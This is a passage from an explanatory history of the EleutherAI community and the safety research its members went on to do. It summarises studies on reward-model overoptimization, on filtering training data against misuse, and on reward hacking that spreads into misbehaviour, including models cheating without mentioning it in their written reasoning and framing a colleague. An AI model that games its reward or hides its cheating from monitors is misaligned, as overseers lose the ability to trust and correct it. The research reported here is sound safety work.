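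Castricato moved to EleutherAI within weeks of the Forbes report. CarperAI's staff and computers came from Stability, so it would have been very exposed to Stability's money trouble. That trouble may have ended CarperAI, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Meta's release of LLaMA had also weakened the case for spending heavily on a new open model. It is also unclear when Stability stopped supporting the institute.

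### The EleutherAI Institute

The institute was better protected because it had more donors. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, they included Stability, Hugging Face, the design company Canva, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, and Nat Friedman, who had also invested in Conjecture. Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner head of alignment, and Shivanshu Purohit head of engineering. Leahy and Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of North Carolina, joined the board. Leahy's own company kept its research private by default, while the institute he was helping to guide promised to work in public.

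When the institute launched in March 2023, EleutherAI said that more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full time. It did not say that the institute employed all of them, so the smaller staff in 2026 does not necessarily mean that the institute shrank.

The institute no longer tried to build the largest open model. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen from first to a three-way tie for sixth in size among open models, and the largest open model was as big as GPT-3. Because researchers could get large models elsewhere, EleutherAI's members felt free to study them.

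Their first major project of this kind was Pythia, a set of models Biderman designed to study how a network changes during training. The team released it in December 2022 in sizes from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, and published snapshots from throughout training and the order of the training data. Researchers can use these to look for when a model memorized a passage and check whether a larger model did so sooner. Two papers cited Pythia within a week of its release.

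Another project, the "tuned lens", translates the activity at each layer of a network into a guess at the next word, so that researchers can see how the model's prediction changes from layer to layer. Nora Belrose finished it and went on to look for signs of deception inside models. People on Huebner's side of the institute were interested in agents that tamper with their own rewards. A real system's reward is part of the world the system can act on, although textbooks usually treat it as coming from outside. One project modified Minetest, an open-source building game, to test whether agents would learn to tamper with their rewards.

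The members had also learned how unreliable tests of language models can be. On one multiple-choice exam, they could grade a model by the probability it gave to either the letter of the right answer or its full wording. EleutherAI found that switching to the full wording raised the score about as much as increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Its free testing software, the Evaluation Harness, helps researchers run tests the same way and became a standard tool for open models.

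By 2026 the institute's safety research covered deception, flattery and models' awareness of being tested. EleutherAI also runs a program with the safety organization FAR.AI to make open-weight models safer during their initial training. The program bears on the old dispute over releasing models, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

*Deep Ignorance*, a study with the UK government's AI Security Institute published in August 2025, tried to deal with that problem. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if its training text left out the dangerous subject. They chose knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents in the training text, and a second model to determine which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing power.

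The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the models on biological-threat material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterward could withstand.

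This is good evidence that developers can release a model's weights without handing over everything it might have learned. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering also works better on factual knowledge than on habits such as deception, which a developer cannot remove by deleting a topic from the training data.

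The institute has also tried to fix the Pile's consent problem. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, which contains only openly licensed and public-domain text.

### MedARC, LAION and OpenBioML

Tanishq Abraham, a member of the server, founded MedARC to apply language models and similar technology to medicine. EleutherAI lists MedARC, Conjecture and CarperAI as organizations that its researchers left to start. MedARC clearly came out of the server, but it did not focus on AI safety.

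LAION is a volunteer group best known for two huge collections of images with captions. EleutherAI described it as a similar organization that emerged at the same time, and did not list it among the organizations its members had left to found. The two communities shared interests and data. For example, LAION helped organize Open Assistant, whose volunteers wrote and rated many of the conversations that CarperAI's team used for StableVicuna.

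OpenBioML began as a spinoff Discord server around the work of Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide, who were trying to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It then became a meeting place for biologists and open-source AI developers. EleutherAI listed it beside LAION, so it is safer to treat it as a neighboring community than as an organization founded by people who had left EleutherAI.

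## Members who joined AI companies and public bodies

Two of the server's three founders, Leo Gao and Sid Black, later took jobs at much larger organizations. Gao went to OpenAI, whose closed model the server's members had set out to copy, and Black joined a British government institute after leaving Conjecture. In these jobs, both have studied how a model can learn during training to get high scores without doing what people wanted.

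### Gao's experiment with a stand-in for people

At OpenAI, Gao studied a known weakness of RLHF. The reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want, so a language model trained too hard to maximize it eventually gives worse answers. Researchers had often seen this but had not measured it carefully, because doing so would take a huge number of human judgments.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges to avoid the cost. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers treated its scores as the truth, so in each pair of answers to the same prompt, they labeled the one with the higher score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between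 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers actually improved.

They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, so the model's weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, the weights change until the model tends to write answers that the proxy scores highly. For this they used PPO, which trlX later offered.

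To compare light and heavy optimization, they needed a measure of how far the answers had moved from the original model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the new answers of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the same quantity as in trlX's penalty. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

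Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how quickly the true score climbs, and β sets how strongly further optimization drags it down. Each method has its own values. The scores start at zero, the average for the original model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score (R) |
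|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak comes at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Someone watching only the proxy score would see it rise in every row of the table and have no reason to stop at 147. Under reinforcement learning, the decline is gentler because log d grows more slowly than d. That second formula probably fails very close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

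One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, though, and the gold model's scores were also imperfect. With 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole that the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

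Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. Proxies held up better against optimization if they were larger or trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty, as most RLHF projects do, worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

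### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy explains only part of the result. If the proxy score is the true score plus noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly means choosing answers whose scores were raised by noise. When the true score and the noise are both normally distributed, the true score rises by a fraction Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) of the rise in the proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. This kind of error reduces the improvement but never makes answers worse.

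Gao and colleagues thought the fall came mainly from pushing the model toward outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training comparisons. The proxy would then reward length without limit, and the language model would write far too much. Collecting new comparisons during the run should help. If a run covers the distance d in k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, then each round covers d/k and the total becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than covering d in one round. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test.

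The experiment left out the most important case for people worried about very capable AI, in which a model understands how its score is calculated and deliberately manipulates it. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do that and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Using the gold model also hid a second gap, between the answers people pick and what they actually want.

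### What later work found

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. It also cites methods that reduce the problem, such as combining several reward models or lowering the scores of answers whose quality is uncertain.

They added a rule for the amount of data, where Gao's team had found no clean pattern. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). For simplicity, they assume that each possible answer's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve. Comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared, so a model can at most pick the best of the compared answers. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of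 draws grows, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the best achievable gain by only about 41%. The rule also gives a stopping point, because raising K much above log M brings no further gain and risks the decline that Gao measured.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, but they also used a reward model in place of people. Together, the two studies are good evidence for the curves but weaker evidence that a reward model is a realistic substitute for human judgment.

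### Gao's interpretability research

Gao then moved into interpretability. In 2024 he led a paper on scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders, which Conjecture had tried in late 2022. According to dblp's publication list, *Leo Gao*, he also contributed to a 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (late 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to train a network that was easier to understand, instead of using a sparse autoencoder to interpret one after training. They forced most of its weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the network that the task did not need. This left a small circuit, often with neurons that matched natural concepts.

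In an accompanying post, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers wrote that weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so companies will probably never build their leading models this way. They hoped to train one moderately large model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, that people could understand completely. Five years after the server opened, nobody could yet explain how a model that capable works. Gao was still at OpenAI when the paper came out, and there is no sign that he has left.

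### Sid Black at the AI Security Institute

After Conjecture, Black joined the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. *Sid Black*, a biography from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes his work there as building tests of autonomy, or how much an AI agent could do without people. By March 2026 he was on AISI's Model Transparency team, which published a study on a subject close to Gao's earlier work.

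Anthropic had reported that a model which learns to cheat on programming tasks can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not check this on Claude because they had neither its weights nor the details of its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, all of them open-weight. Olmo was especially useful because its developers had released snapshots from every stage of training. EleutherAI had argued for publishing weights to make this sort of research possible.

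The team gave the models programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, it described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another, it first trained the models on about 70,000 invented news stories, blog posts and papers about the loopholes, then left the loopholes out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to use the loopholes in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

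Bad behavior elsewhere was much less consistent. Averaged over six tests, the Olmo models trained on the invented documents misbehaved about 6% to 13% of the time. Most of the misbehavior came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which one run reached 65%. That figure is hard to interpret, because a version of the same model trained without loopholes had also drifted slightly toward misbehavior. Golechha and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty made some models more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning. They suspected this silent cheating was one reason the misbehavior spread less than in Anthropic's experiment.

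Black stayed in safety research when he moved to the institute, which could study misbehavior without having to sell anything. His work there has also included tools for other researchers. His posts on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, include one on vLLM-Lens, software for reading and altering a model's internal activity while it runs.

### Other moves to AI companies

Jason Phang, who led the writing of EleutherAI's 2022 history of itself, was already a doctoral student at New York University when he worked on the Pile. He later joined OpenAI and in 2025 was first author of a study with the MIT Media Lab on ChatGPT use and emotional well-being. Horace He worked at Meta on PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build neural networks, and in 2025 moved to Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief. Hailey Schoelkopf, who helped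 develop Pythia and the Evaluation Harness at EleutherAI, went to Anthropic.

It is hard to tell from an employer's name whether someone works on safety. Schoelkopf's new company describes itself as focused on safety, but it also builds some of the world's most capable models. Phang's study was about possible harm to users, which OpenAI would call safety, though it has little to do with controlling a powerful AI.

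### Where the Pile's authors went

Individual careers are easy to cherry-pick, so a fixed list is a fairer test of whether the server supplied safety researchers. The table sorts the Pile paper's twelve authors by the latest job for which there is good evidence from 2025 or 2026.

| Latest known work | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 2 | Leo Gao, Sid Black |
| Other AI work | 4 | Stella Biderman, Horace He, Connor Leahy, Jason Phang |
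| Work outside AI | 0 | None confirmed |
| Unknown | 6 | Charles Foster, Laurence Golding, Travis Hoppe, Noa Nabeshima, Shawn Presser, Anish Thite |

"Unknown" means only that the count has no confirmed recent job for that person. A more thorough search would probably find where several of them work, and some may well work on safety. Nabeshima, for example, published research on sparse autoencoders in late 2024. The number of safety researchers could therefore be anywhere from two to eight.

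Two of the placements are also debatable. Leahy is in the second row because he works on policy at ControlAI, but his whole job is about the danger of superintelligent AI. Biderman runs an institute that does safety research along with much other work. If both count as safety, the minimum rises from two to four. Job titles aren't enough to decide such cases. AISI's *Sid Black* gives his title as research engineer, while MATS calls him a research scientist, and neither title mentions safety.

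Even a complete count would overstate the server's influence on its ordinary members. Its first big paper came from some of its most active people, while many others only read the chat or helped for a week. There is also no comparison group. AI safety grew a great deal after 2020, and equally keen programmers who never found the server might have entered the field at a similar rate.

### Did the server train people or gather them?

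The founders are the clearest examples on the list of people who went into safety, but they are also the people the server is least likely to have recruited. Leahy had tried to copy GPT-2 before the server existed, and all three founders chose to start a project whose members soon gave safety as one of their main reasons for it. The server seems to have brought together people who were already interested more than it recruited new ones. Phang was also training as a researcher elsewhere.

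Members' own stories are better evidence that the server taught skills than that it drew people to AI safety. Newcomers such as the web developer Golding and the undergraduate Eric Hallahan learned to clean data and train models there, but those skills are useful for any kind of AI work. Shivanshu Purohit is one of the few members who credited the server with drawing them to AI safety.

The server probably both made people into capable AI researchers and turned them toward safety, though the evidence for the first is stronger. Some of them would have found another way into the field. In 2020 it was harder than it is now for someone without a degree in the subject to work on a large language model, so the server may have mattered most to people like Golding.

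EleutherAI's mentoring program, the Summer of Open AI Research, has somewhat better data because it recorded how many people started. The name refers to open research, not to OpenAI. The idea came from a chat on the server about the many newcomers who wanted to help but did not know how. EleutherAI first ran the program in August 2025, at short notice and with no budget. It expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects, and 99 of them were still active at the end. By May 2026 their work had led to at least four papers at conference workshops, which were the first publications for most of the participants involved.

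Keeping 70% of unpaid beginners to the end is impressive for a community that had always struggled to retain volunteers. The program's value to safety is less obvious, because only one of the four papers, on reducing false statements by language models, has much bearing on it. The others are about continuing piano pieces, compressing audio and how poorly image models understand space. The 2026 program focused more on safety. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026) lists a five-week online program whose projects include detecting models that reach right answers for the wrong reasons, and finding prompts that keep a model from picking up bad habits in training.

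The program also chose fewer than a third of its applicants, so its graduates' later success partly reflects who got in. One graduate, a physicist named Charles, became a fellow at MATS just afterwards. He already knew the mathematics and wanted to work on AI, but he thought the program had made him look like an aspiring researcher rather than a "physicist bandwagoning to AI".
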